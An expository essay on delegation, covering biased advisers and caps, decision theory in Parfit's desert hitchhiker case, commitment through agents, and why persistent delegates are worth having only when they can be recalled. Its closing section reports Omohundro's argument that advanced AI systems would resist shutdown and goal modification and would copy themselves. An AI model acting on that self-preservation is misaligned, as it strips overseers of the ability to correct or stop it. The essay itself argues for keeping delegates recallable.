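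A museum experiment suggests that people may dislike such initiative even when they like its results. *Redefining User Expectations* (2023) reports how 84 visitors to the Palazzo delle Esposizioni in Rome used Nao, a humanoid robot, to arrange a virtual tour on a computer screen. The visitors told Nao which period of art they preferred. When it gave literal help, it chose the most important works from that period. When it gave critical help, it also considered factors such as how well the visitor tolerated crowds, and it could include important works from other periods.

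The researchers had expected critical help to make visitors more satisfied with both the tour and the robot's behaviour. As the robot took more freedom, satisfaction with the tour rose, but satisfaction with the robot fell. The crowds were simulated, so the robot's initiative did not spare anybody a real queue. Visitors might have forgiven the robot more readily if it had just saved them an hour of standing.

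### A gauge that reads too high

So far the delegate has wanted what the user wants. Now suppose a landlady who lives abroad orders heating oil for a block of flats. Each month she wants to replace exactly what the boiler has burned, which she considers equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1 tonne. The tank has plenty of room, but an order that is too large ties up her money, and one that is too small runs down the reserve. Her loss is the square of the error, so an error of 0.2 tonnes causes four times the loss of an error of 0.1.

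If she has to decide without any information, her best order is 0.5 tonnes. Her average loss is then 1/12, or about 0.083.

A gauge on the boiler would solve her problem, even if it always read 0.1 too high. When it showed 0.5, she would order 0.4. A known bias in a gauge does no harm, because subtracting it does not change what the gauge shows next month.

Suppose she has a caretaker instead of a gauge, and he knows exactly how much oil the boiler has burned. The tenants shout at him when the heating fails, so he wants every order to be 0.1 tonnes larger than she does. His loss is the square of the difference between the actual order and the one he wants. His bias, b, is therefore 0.1, the same as the gauge's, and she knows this.

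If the boiler has burned 0.4 tonnes and she orders whatever he reports, he reports 0.5. If she starts subtracting 0.1, he reports 0.6. He adds 0.1 more than he expects her to subtract, so no correction he expects will work.

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), worked out how much such a person can still communicate. They looked for an equilibrium, in which neither side would do better by changing only its own strategy. The caretaker can credibly say "low" or "high", but he can't credibly report an exact figure. Let x be the amount at which he switches from "low" to "high". When he says "low", the landlady knows only that the boiler burned between 0 and x, so she orders x/2. When he says "high", she orders (1 + x)/2.

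If the boiler has burned exactly x, he must be indifferent between the two words. The amount he wants, x + 0.1, must therefore be halfway between the two orders:

x + 0.1 = (1 + 2x)/4

This gives x = 0.3, and the orders are 0.15 and 0.65. If the boiler has burned 0.25, he would like an order of 0.35. That is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so he says "low", as she expects.

The average squared error within a range of width w is w²/12. The boiler burns a "low" amount 30% of the time and a "high" amount 70% of the time, so the landlady's average loss is

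0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 ≈ 0.031

He cannot convey more than this. In any equilibrium of this kind, each range has to be 4b, or 0.4, wider than the one below it. Three ranges would need a total width of at least 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, but there is only 1 tonne to divide. If his bias were 0.25 or more, even two ranges would not fit and his advice would be worthless. The best she can hope for from advice is 0.031, and this is not guaranteed, because there is always an equilibrium in which she ignores him and he says anything he likes.

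### How large an order to allow

The landlady could also let the caretaker place the order himself. He would always order 0.1 tonnes too much, and her loss would be 0.1² = 0.010, about a third of her loss when she takes his advice.

Although she keeps the final decision when he only advises her, in the advice equilibrium he is in effect choosing between two orders, 0.15 and 0.65. These are right on average, but a single order may be wrong by as much as 0.35. When he places the order himself, it is always wrong by 0.1.

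The landlady can do better still by limiting how much the caretaker may order. In his 1977 doctoral thesis and in *On the Theory of Delegation* (1984), Bengt Holmström studied which range of decisions a user should leave to a better-informed delegate. The landlady doesn't need a lower limit, because the caretaker never orders too little. Suppose she tells him to order as much as he likes up to a cap, c.

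The cap affects him only when he would like to order more than c, which happens when the boiler has burned more than c − b. In those cases he orders exactly c. The cap should therefore be the order she would choose herself if she knew only that the boiler had burned between c − b and 1. That is the midpoint of the range:

c = (c − b + 1)/2, so c = 1 − b

With a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.9. To find her loss, divide the cases in two. When the boiler has burned less than 1 − 2b, the caretaker adds b and she loses b². When it has burned more, he orders 1 − b, and the errors are spread evenly over a range of width 2b, so that the average loss is (2b)²/12, or b²/3. Weighting each by its probability gives

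b² × (1 − 2b) + (b²/3) × 2b = b² − 4b³/3

For b = 0.1 this is about 0.0087. The cap helps because it stops him from ordering more than the boiler could have burned and corrects his order when the amount is close to the top of the range.

Forbidding some orders in the middle would increase her loss. Suppose she rules out orders between 0.4 and 0.6. When he wants 0.45 he will order 0.4, and when he wants 0.55 he will order 0.6. These changes cancel out on average, so they leave his bias in place and add variation around it. When he wants an order in the forbidden range, her average loss rises from 0.010 to about 0.013.

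The same calculations for other biases give the following average losses:

| Bias | Deciding alone | Best advice | Full delegation | Delegation with a cap of 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

Wouter Dessein compared full delegation with advice in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) and found that a user should prefer to delegate as long as the conflict of aims is not too large compared with her own uncertainty. In this example, full delegation is better whenever advice would be worth anything. Its relative advantage grows as the bias shrinks, because even a slight conflict of aims makes exact reports impossible to believe but does little damage to delegated decisions. When the bias is 0.3, she would do better to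 order 0.5 every month than to give the caretaker full freedom, but he is still worth using with a cap of 0.7. At a bias of 0.5, the cap falls to 0.5, and she might as well decide alone.

These results assume, among other things, that she can keep her word and let the caretaker's order stand. If he orders 0.5 tonnes, she can work out that the boiler burned 0.4, and she will be tempted to reduce the order. But once he expects her to do so, he will order more, his orders will become only advice, and she will lose what she gained by delegating.

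Another assumption is that she knows his bias. If she thinks it is 0.1 when it is really 0.3, a cap of 0.9 gives her a loss of 0.063. This is worse than the 0.054 she could have achieved, but much better than the 0.090 she would lose without a cap. A cap therefore also gives her some protection if she has misjudged his bias.

The model also leaves out payments. If the caretaker's losses were in money, the landlady could charge him 0.2 per tonne, on the same scale as the losses, and he would then order exactly what she wanted. The model also assumes that he knows, without any effort, how much oil the boiler has burned. If he had to measure it in the cellar, more freedom over the order might give him more reason to go, while a tight limit might make going pointless. Finally, the model assumes that only the landlady responds to him. If he had to haggle with an oil merchant, she might even want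 a caretaker whose aims differed from hers.

### Managed parts of one mind

Some people think a mind pursues its larger aims by setting up smaller processes that pursue aims of their own. If so, the mind faces a similar question about how much freedom to leave them. A 2026 proposal distinguishes managed from unmanaged processes, where the difference is a matter of degree, and suggests that this captures much of the familiar distinction between wanting something as a means and wanting it for its own sake.

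Suppose someone wants caffeine and decides on coffee, but the machine is broken, so she makes tea instead. An unmanaged process for getting coffee would keep directing her to a café even though the tea had already given her what she wanted. A managed process stops when it no longer serves the larger aim. Here the clause "for as long as she has it" in the definition of goal adoption applies within a single mind.

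According to the proposal, a mind may manage such a process by restricting what it can consider, monitoring it and shutting it down when necessary. But blocking a few unwanted lines of thought tends to block many useful ones too, so closely managed processes become weaker. The alternative is to rely on processes, or colleagues, that would cooperate because of what they value. The landlady's cap shows that a restriction can avoid this loss if she knows exactly which choices would harm her. A ban on the middle of the range also removes good choices, so it is closer to the problem described in the proposal.

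Critics of the proposal doubt that human minds contain many such agents. They think a person has one capacity for planning, which serves different goals in turn, while competing urges influence her mostly through learned associations. In one of their examples, someone trying to save money is tempted to buy a pizza very quickly, before he can notice what it costs. The urge may only have made hurrying feel attractive, without any part of him planning to keep him from thinking about the price. If so, managing an urge is more like operating an instrument than supervising a delegate, and he would avoid the pizza shop rather than try to bargain with his appetite.

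### What has to go with the task

A caretaker told to order oil also needs an account with the supplier, and the supplier has to know that he may use it. Castelfranchi, in *Grounding Organizations in the Minds of the Agents*, notes that delegation in organisations usually passes on resources and some responsibility or duty, as well as part of a plan.

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) develop this into a framework for delegation among AI systems and people. They say that besides allocating the task, the parties have to transfer authority, responsibility and accountability, specify roles and boundaries, make the intention clear and establish trust. They worry that existing methods for dividing work among AI agents mostly split up the task and neglect the rest.

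A delegate can give critical help only if the intention is clear. If the caretaker knows only that he must order 0.4 tonnes from a certain supplier, he cannot respond sensibly when that supplier runs out. He also has to be willing to speak up. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where large differences in rank and experience can stop junior crew members from raising concerns. They also describe a "zone of indifference", the range of instructions that someone carries out without thinking about them. In a long chain of delegates with wide zones of indifference, a small misunderstanding at the top can pass all the way down unquestioned. They want AI agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to challenge or refer to a human.

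A delegate should have less authority than it might find convenient. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent passing on part of its task should pass on only the permissions needed for that part. If the caretaker sends his nephew to meet the oil lorry, the nephew needs the key to the yard but not the password to the supplier's account. This limits the damage if the nephew makes a mistake or someone tricks him. A delegate should also have more freedom when its actions can be undone, so drafting an email requires less supervision than sending it.

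For delegates with little reputation, they suggest caps on the value of transactions, like the landlady's limit on orders. Her limit corrects for a known difference in aims, so she would set it even for a caretaker who never made a mistake. The suggested caps also limit the damage from incompetence or fraud when the user does not yet know what the delegate is like.

One of their proposals is harder to reconcile with leaving a task open. They would allow delegation only if someone can verify the result precisely, and would otherwise divide the task further until each part can be checked. This works well for code that has to pass a set of tests. But the landlady needs the caretaker because she cannot check how much oil the boiler has burned, and dividing his task would not help her. Elsewhere they accept that such tasks require either a highly trusted delegate or expensive oversight.

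All this takes time and money, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, so they expect that tasks below some level of complexity are not worth delegating. For example, a manager standing beside the park gate with the key in her pocket should probably open it herself.

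## Means that respond to what they expect of the user

When the caretaker reported how much oil the boiler had burned, he added whatever he expected the landlady to subtract. A gauge could not do this, because an instrument responds only to what has already happened to it. A car starts for anyone who turns the key, but a driver may refuse to set off if he expects his passenger not to pay.

A user who wants a driver's help therefore has to think about how she will act later, because what he expects her to do affects what he does now. But when the time comes to do it, she may already have everything she wanted from him.

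### A promise in the desert

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and offers a great reward for a lift home, payable on arrival. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he would break his promise. The driver can tell, and Parfit spends the night in the desert.

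Parfit argues that the man cannot decide to keep the promise, even though deciding to would get him home, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. He would first have to become someone who keeps promises even when doing so is worse for him. If he had found an abandoned car with the key in it, the car would have taken him home whatever he meant to do about its owner.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put figures on the story. A hitchhiker is dying in the desert, and a driver will take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to him. He cannot make her pay, but he can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind is as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. If a free rescue counts as 0 and the driver is equally good at recognising honest promises, someone who promises and will pay can expect

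0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

and someone who promises but will not pay can expect

0.99 × (−1,000,000) + 0.01 × 0 = −990,000

With these payoffs, people who will pay do better as long as the driver judges correctly more than about 50.03% of the time, so he only needs to be slightly better than chance.

### At the cash machine

Suppose the driver believed the hitchhiker and has taken her to the city. Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it would cause. Paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened, and it costs $1,000, so the theory recommends walking away. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by how good the news of having done it would be. The hitchhiker already knows she is safe, so the only news in her paying would be that she was $1,000 poorer, and this theory also recommends walking away.

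The two theories disagree if she has to choose earlier. Suppose the driver has already decided whether to rescue her, but she does not yet know his decision. She must send her bank a sealed instruction about whether to pay him if he rescues her. He will never see it, but he has predicted it with 99% accuracy. Under causal decision theory, she should instruct the bank not to pay, since nothing she writes can change his decision. Under evidential decision theory, she should instruct it to pay, because doing so would be excellent evidence that he will rescue her. This version has the structure of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that Robert Nozick published in 1969.

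Yudkowsky and Soares propose a third theory, functional decision theory, which recommends paying in both versions. A person who follows it treats her choice as the output of a fixed procedure and considers which output would have the best results. The driver predicted her choice by modelling how she decides, so his model and her decision are like two accurate calculators doing the same sum. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines the sum having a different answer on one has to imagine the same on the other. At the cash machine, she therefore compares paying, at −10,990, with not paying, at −990,000, because if her procedure leads her not to pay, the driver has probably left her to die. She pays, even though she can see that she is in the city.

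The theory does not treat every correlation this way. In a standard thought experiment, a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend smoking, because the lesion does not model anybody's decision. As a test, they consider which commitments a follower of causal decision theory would make in advance. She would commit to paying the driver, since this would make him more likely to rescue her, but not to giving up smoking, since this would not make her less likely to have the lesion.

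### The case for keeping the money

The hitchhiker has already been rescued, and she would rather keep her $1,000. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz makes this point with the case of someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers tend to avoid people who refuse. Schwarz answers that the victim is already being blackmailed, and that avoiding it "isn't on the table". By the same reasoning, the hitchhiker can no longer be left in the desert.

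In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, William MacAskill defends the general principle that someone who is certain what each option will give her should choose the one that gives her most. In his example, she must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb, which a predictor put there after predicting that she would take the right-hand box. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends taking the left-hand box and burning to death, because people who would do so almost never find a bomb there.

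Abram Demski replied in the comments that one should judge a policy by the probabilities before anyone saw the bomb. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, a policy of taking the left-hand box costs a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar on average, while the alternative costs $100. That is a good reason to adopt the policy beforehand, but the person looking at the bomb knows she is the exception. The hitchhiker's case is much less extreme, because people disposed to pay lose only $1,000 when things go as planned.

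Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it would be rational to bind oneself to pay, it must also be rational to act as though one had. A person stranded in a desert would then not need to find a way to bind themselves, which may be hard to do there. Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that people who follow their theory get rescued and most others do not.

Schwarz replies that this depends on how one measures success. Among people at the cash machine, those who keep the money are $1,000 better off. Followers of functional decision theory do better overall only because more of them reach the machine. He accepts that an engineer designing an agent should take this into account, but he thinks the theory would sometimes fail even by that standard. Suppose a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision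 theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. Since he prefers a miserable existence to none, following the theory means having children and being miserable.

Parfit accepted that it may be rational to become someone who pays, but denied that this makes paying rational. He imagines a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so threats no longer work on him. The drug also leads him to beg the robber to go on torturing him. Taking the drug was rational, but the begging is not. MacAskill likewise recommends judging acts and dispositions separately, and mentions the hitchhiker as a case where this helps.

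David Gauthier rejected this separation. As Stephen Darwall explains, Gauthier observed that people who keep mutually beneficial agreements often do better, because others would not otherwise make such agreements with them. Gauthier concluded that a theory requiring people to keep these agreements is the correct theory of rational conduct, not just a useful one to believe. Parfit writes in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001) that Gauthier conceded that acting morally may be worse for us, and that we may know this when we do it.

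The robbery shows that a useful state of mind does not make everything it leads to rational. It is a weaker guide to the hitchhiker's case, because the robber gives up once the man stops responding to threats, whatever mad thing the man does next, whereas the driver predicted this particular payment. Both sides agree that in the desert the hitchhiker should want to be someone who would pay, and that at the cash machine she would be richer if she did not pay. They disagree about which of these facts determines whether paying is rational. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests a different reason to pay, which is to cooperate with one's past self, and this requires no new decision theory.

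MacAskill also questions why it should matter so much whether a causal chain passes through another agent. A series of cases could run from a driver who thinks hard about his passenger's character to an automatic gate that stays shut if a sensor detects a blush. If functional decision theory treats the driver and the gate differently, its advice must change somewhere in the series, perhaps because of a trivial difference. But someone still in the desert can avoid this problem by working out whether becoming trustworthy would change the response she gets. It would change the gate's response as well as the driver's, because whoever built the gate knew that liars blush. If the gate opened only for Scots because Scots tend to pay their debts, becoming trustworthy would not help her.

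### Forecasting a choice and forecasting the weather

The driver must also decide whether to take her. Suppose the trip costs him $200 in time and petrol, he cares only about money, and he thinks she will pay with probability p. His expected gain is 1,000p − 200 dollars, so he should take her if p is above 0.2. The traveller choosing between a tunnel and a ring road used the probability of a traffic jam in the same way.

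Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, explored the consequences for game theory of adopting the subjective view that a probability expresses a person's own degree of belief. A player can then choose the option with the highest expected utility using only her own forecast of what the others will do. Game theorists had mostly been looking for "solution concepts", which pick out how rational players would play against each other. One example is equilibrium, which Crawford and Sobel used to work out what an adviser like the caretaker could credibly report. Kadane and Larkey thought this search obscured the difference between how people should play and how they do play. On their approach, it seems to matter little whether a game has two players or many, and more whether they play it once or repeatedly.

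In a 1982 comment, John Harsanyi objected that *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games* throws away information. If the players are rational and expect each other to be, a forecast should take this into account. He added that game theory can help people form reasonable expectations even about opponents who are not fully rational.

Suppose three of the last ten strangers the driver rescued have paid him. If he sets p at 0.3, he expects to gain $100 and should take the hitchhiker. But if he knows that she follows causal decision theory, cares only about money and will never see him again, p should be close to 0, whatever the others did. If he asks for her passport as security, p should rise, even though he has never asked for security before. Harsanyi is right that a forecast of what people will do should take account of their reasons for acting. But if the driver knew only that the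 hitchhiker was rational, he still couldn't predict whether she would pay, because philosophers disagree about whether a rational person would.

Kadane and Larkey pointed out that a game between rational players need not end in an equilibrium, as Isaac Levi notes in *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*. They are right that rationality often leaves more than one possibility open. For example, two cars meeting on a narrow track can pass if both drivers pull to their left or both pull to their right. If one driver comes from a country where people drive on the left and the other from a country where they drive on the right, they may collide even if each makes a sensible forecast. Both need to know the local custom, which they cannot work out from each other's rationality.

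So the driver may use a probability for the hitchhiker's choice in the standard formula, but he cannot always estimate it as he would the chance of rain. The economist Robert Sugden (1991) questioned whether game theory is coherent when it requires a player to treat an opponent's acts as states of nature while also recognising that the opponent is rational in the same sense. Unlike rain, an opponent's act may depend on her forecast of the player's act, which in turn depends on his forecast of hers.

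### Sending someone who wants something else

The hitchhiker could also become trustworthy without changing her decision theory. Schwarz suggests that the way to design agents who resist blackmail is to change what they care about, for example by making them too proud to give in. If cheating the driver would make the hitchhiker feel more than $1,000 worth of shame, she should pay, according to causal decision theory. People cannot change their feelings at will, but they can sometimes send someone with different motives.

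In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) explained why this can be an advantage. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer says he will not pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But if he makes a binding bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more, paying even $17,000 would cost him $22,000. Once he shows her the bet, she has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. He has told her nothing false, unlike many people who manipulate others. She can try to undo the bet, though, by offering the third party a modest sum to cancel it.

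Schelling describes two ways in which an agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. In the first, the agent's instructions are difficult or impossible to change. A company's board might authorise its agent to pay up to $16,000 and then not meet again for several months. The agent is useful here because he has no freedom to concede, so a letter with a final offer might work just as well.

In the second, the agent has its own incentives. Suppose a motorist wants compensation for an accident, but suing would cost $3,000 and recover only $2,000. The other side can expect her to back down if she threatens to sue. Her insurance company has more to gain from suing, because it will negotiate over many later accidents and needs a reputation for carrying out its threats. If that reputation is worth more than $1,000 to it in this case, its threat is believable. The motorist benefits from having an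 agent whose aims differ from hers, although the same sort of difference lost the landlady money when she relied on her caretaker.

The other side must be able to see the commitment. If the seller does not know about the limit on the buyer's agent, she may hold out for $18,000 and lose a sale that both sides wanted. Commitment is also risky when both sides can use it. If the buyer's agent cannot go above $16,000 and the seller's cannot go below $19,000, there will be no sale, although any price in between might have suited both buyer and seller.

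### A manager paid to sell too much

*Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies owners who choose their managers' incentives with a competitor in mind. Each of two owners cares only about profit but can pay her manager partly for sales revenue. Such a manager gives full weight to revenue but only partial weight to costs, so he produces as if each unit cost less to make than it does.

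In a simple case of their model, the firms make identical goods, and the price exceeds the cost of a unit by 12 minus the total output. If the firms make q₁ and q₂, the first earns

q₁ × (12 − q₁ − q₂)

Without delegation, each owner earns the most by producing half the difference between 12 and the other's output. Each therefore produces 4 units, and the margin on each unit is 12 − 8 = 4, so each earns 16.

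Now suppose that the first owner openly commits a manager to sell more, while the second still runs her own firm. The second will respond by making (12 − q₁)/2, so the first owner's profit will be

q₁ × (12 − q₁ − (12 − q₁)/2) = q₁ × (6 − q₁/2)

The first owner's profit is highest when q₁ is 6. She can get her manager to produce 6 units by paying him so that he acts as if each unit cost 3 less than it does. The rival then cuts her own output to 3, and the margin falls to 3 per unit. The first owner earns 18 and the rival earns 9.

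If both owners use this strategy, each manager acts as if a unit cost 2.4 less than it does, and neither firm gives way as much:

| Who appoints a manager to sell more | Outputs | Margin per unit | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither owner | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 |
| The first owner only | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 |
| Both owners | 4.8 and 4.8 | 2.4 | 11.52 and 11.52 |

Both owners would be better off if neither had given her manager these incentives, but neither can gain by withdrawing them alone. An owner who went back to maximising profit herself, while the other owner's manager kept his incentives, would produce only 3.2 units and earn 10.24.

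The appointment helps the first owner only because the rival responds to it. If the owner kept the manager's incentives secret, the rival would go on making 4. The manager, expecting this, would make 5.5, the margin would fall to 2.5, and the owner would earn 13.75 instead of 16. The owner would do no better if the rival knew about the appointment but could not change her own output, perhaps because a river drove the rival's mill at a fixed rate. Fershtman and Judd conclude that each owner will want everyone to know her manager's incentives.

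An owner who forecast her rival's output only from past records would expect an output of 4 whatever she did, and would see no reason to hire such a manager. To see the advantage, she has to work out how a profit-seeking rival would respond to the manager, as Harsanyi recommended.

An owner can also protect herself against this strategy by ordering her manager to make exactly 4 units. The other owner then gains nothing from hiring an aggressive manager, because her manager will not give way. But a manager with a fixed order cannot adjust to changes in demand, and Fershtman and Judd assume that owners hire managers partly because managers can observe market conditions and respond to them.

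The direction of the effect depends on how the firms compete. If they sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices, each owner wants her manager to be less aggressive, because a rival who sees him charge more will charge more too. Both owners earn more, and their customers pay more. Sklivas also found, in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987), that delegation makes firms more competitive when they choose quantities and less competitive when they choose prices. In Fershtman and Judd's model with quantities, the distortion disappears as the number of firms grows, and a monopolist has no reason to introduce it.

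The first owner also has to convince her rival that she will not quietly change the manager's incentives back. Once the rival has cut her output to 3, the first owner would earn most by making 4.5, which would give her 20.25 instead of 18. A rival who expected this would not cut her output so far. Like the hitchhiker at the cash machine, the owner would gain by going back on what she led someone else to expect, but the expectation benefits her only if the other person believes that she will not or cannot go back on it. Fershtman and Judd assume that owners seldom change their managers' contracts, which gives a rival time to learn the incentives and a reason to act on them.

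## Why prefer a means whose effect lasts

Most users want a means whose effect lasts because they want the result to last. Someone who drains a field, for example, wants it to stay dry. An owner, by contrast, wants her manager's contract to last because of its effect on a rival.

Suppose a farmer wants to keep a riverside field dry. She could build a wall along the bank, install a pump with a float that switches it on when the water in the ditch rises, or hire a caretaker and tell him to keep the field dry.

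If she builds the wall, the result of her work lasts. The wall keeps the river out until a flood knocks a hole in it, and the hole then stays. If she installs the pump, a device lasts and keeps restoring the result. It drains the field after an ordinary flood, but not after a branch has jammed the float. If she hires the caretaker, a goal lasts. He can free the float, pile sandbags across a gap or borrow a neighbour's pump, because he varies his means to a fixed end, as William James's Romeo does.

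### Four premises

The argument for preferring the caretaker has four premises:

- The farmer values a dry field over time, not only at one moment.
- Sooner or later something will happen to make it wet.
- Watching the river and making repairs would cost her time and attention.
- An agent can repair damage that nobody foresaw.

The argument does not apply to ends that don't need to last. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the delivery. The person waiting for the milk doesn't need a lasting means either, since a delegate who still wanted to bring milk after the delivery would keep bringing more than the person needed. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about Stuart Russell's remark that "you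 can't fetch coffee if you're dead". An agent fetching coffee needs to survive only until the coffee arrives, while an agent with a broader goal has reasons to survive for much longer.

The other premises are easier to judge with numbers, so I have invented some for illustration. Suppose the field starts dry, and a dry field has a 0.1 probability of flooding in any given month.

 If nobody drains it afterwards, the expected number of dry months out of 50 is

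0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 9

Now suppose that a caretaker drains a flooded field by the following month with probability 0.8. The share of dry months soon settles at a value p for which

p = 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p)

This gives p = 8/9, so the field is dry for about 44 of the 50 months. If the probability of a flood were only 0.001 a month, the field would stay dry for about 49 months without him, so he would hardly be worth his wages.

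The caretaker would deal with only four or five floods in those 50 months, so most of the work he saves the farmer is inspection. Without him, she would have to inspect the field every month because she could not predict when a flood would come.

Suppose the pump's maker planned for half of the floods. The pump clears those as well as the caretaker would, but after any other flood the field stays wet. The expected number of dry months is then about 17, and the caretaker does better only because he also clears the floods that the maker did not plan for. His advantage also depends on whether he remains as willing and able in the last month as in the first. Using the pump avoids the risk that he might resign, though the pump may break down.

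### When the goal is a mistake

The farmer who stops watching the field may also stop noticing whether she should be draining it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that keeping it dry is a mistake, perhaps because the water floods houses downstream instead. A dry month is worth 1 to her if the goal is right and −5 if it is wrong, and a wet month is worth 0. The expected value of a dry month is therefore

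0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2

The caretaker provides about 44 dry months, so his expected value is about −9, compared with about −2 if nobody repairs anything. He does more harm because his repairs add dry months, and each dry month has a negative expected value. If the chance of a mistake were below one in six, that value would be positive, and his persistence would count in his favour again.

The comparison also changes if she can recall the means. Suppose she finds out after five months whether the goal was wrong, and if it was, she lets the water back in. The caretaker's expected value becomes

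0.8 × 44.46 − 0.2 × 5 × 4.46 ≈ 31

where 4.46 is the expected number of dry months in the first five. The same calculation for the other means gives the following values:

| Means | Dry months out of 50 | Value without recall | Value with recall after 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall that nobody repairs | 9 | −2 | 3.5 |
| A pump that clears half the floods | 17 | −3.5 | 10 |
| A caretaker | 44 | −9 | 31 |

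The most persistent means is the best one if the farmer can recall it, but the worst if she can't. She should therefore want an effect that lasts until she ends it, rather than one that continues even when she tries to end it.

### Keeping the option open

Economists have studied part of what recall is worth to her. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land when nobody can undo the development. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with two periods. The owner can develop the land in the first period or wait, and learns at the start of the second how much development and preservation are worth.

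Let B₁ be the benefit in the first period and B₂ the benefit in the second, with 1 for developed land and 0 for preserved land. If she develops now, she can expect

B₁(1) + E[B₂(1)]

If she waits, she can choose the better use once she knows the facts, so she can expect

B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}]

An analyst who ignores the chance to learn would instead work out the average benefit of each use and take the larger. Fisher admits that generations of analysts, himself included, have done this. It undervalues waiting by

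E[max{B₂(0), B₂(1)}] − max{E[B₂(0)], E[B₂(1)]}

This is the option value, which is never negative because someone who chooses after learning the facts can always make the choice she would have made without them. It does not depend on any dislike of risk.

The farmer's second period begins after five months. The caretaker's remaining work is worth 40 to her if the goal is right and −200 if it is wrong, which averages −8. If she could dismiss him but had learned nothing, she would dismiss him and get 0. If she has learned whether the goal is right, she keeps him only if it is, and can expect 0.8 × 40 = 32. The option value is therefore 32, while she loses about 0.9 over the first five months, before she knows.

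Fisher stresses that the option to wait is valuable only if the owner will learn something and can still act on it. Discovering that houses were flooding would not help the farmer if nobody could stop the caretaker. However, the model implies that the owner should develop the land at once if the benefit in the first period is large enough, even though she gives up the option to wait.

### Relying on one's later self

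People also rely on a lasting goal whenever they plan their own future actions. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) asks why we form intentions for the future instead of deciding what to do when the time comes. One reason is that we may not have time to deliberate when we need to act. Another is that we need to coordinate with other people and with our own other plans. For example, once Bratman intends to fly home on Sunday evening, he can rule out the afternoon limousine, which would clash with meeting a friend, and his wife can plan to collect him.

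An intention can do this only if it is fairly stable. In another of Bratman's examples, someone has decided to go to the theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than expected. If she reconsidered, she might choose a concert. But reconsidering takes effort and may upset other plans, so it is worthwhile only if the improvement would outweigh the effort and disruption. Since she cannot calculate this every time, she relies on habits about when to reconsider, and Bratman judges those habits by how well they serve her in the long run. She should still reconsider if she learns that she cannot do what she intended.

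A past decision guides a person's later action without controlling it as a hand controls a lever. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) writes that he expects his earlier intention to persist and lead him to act through the intention he has at the time of action, not to reach its "ghostly hand over time" and shape what he does. In *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy, and the Division of Deliberative Labor*, Ferrero (2010) compares a decision to a division of labour in which the later self normally accepts the earlier self's verdict as it would an expert's, but can overrule it. His *Three Ways of Spilling Ink Tomorrow* cites David Velleman's contrast between deciding to do something later and lighting a fuse.

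When Ulysses had himself tied to the mast so that he could not follow the sirens' song, he chose a means that, like a lit fuse, he could not easily call off. The ropes would have held him even if the ship had caught fire. Bratman counts this as successful self-management but not as self-governance, because it stopped Ulysses from governing himself when the sirens called. An ordinary plan is easier to call off because the person who carries it out can also drop it. The farmer has to get her caretaker to stop, because he is the one carrying out her plan.

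### Delegates who protect their goals

If the farmer can always switch off the pump, it is worth about 10 to her. If the caretaker has probability r of stopping when told to, and otherwise keeps draining the field for all 50 months, he is worth about −9 + 40r to her. She should therefore prefer him to the pump only if r is above roughly 0.47.

There is a well-known argument that r may be low for some agents. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification and themselves from harm. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he imagines a robot that wants only to win as many games of chess as possible. It has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, because it would then win no more games, and from adding draughts to its goal, because it would then play less chess. It might also create other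 agents with the same goal, and then unplugging the robot would not end its effect.

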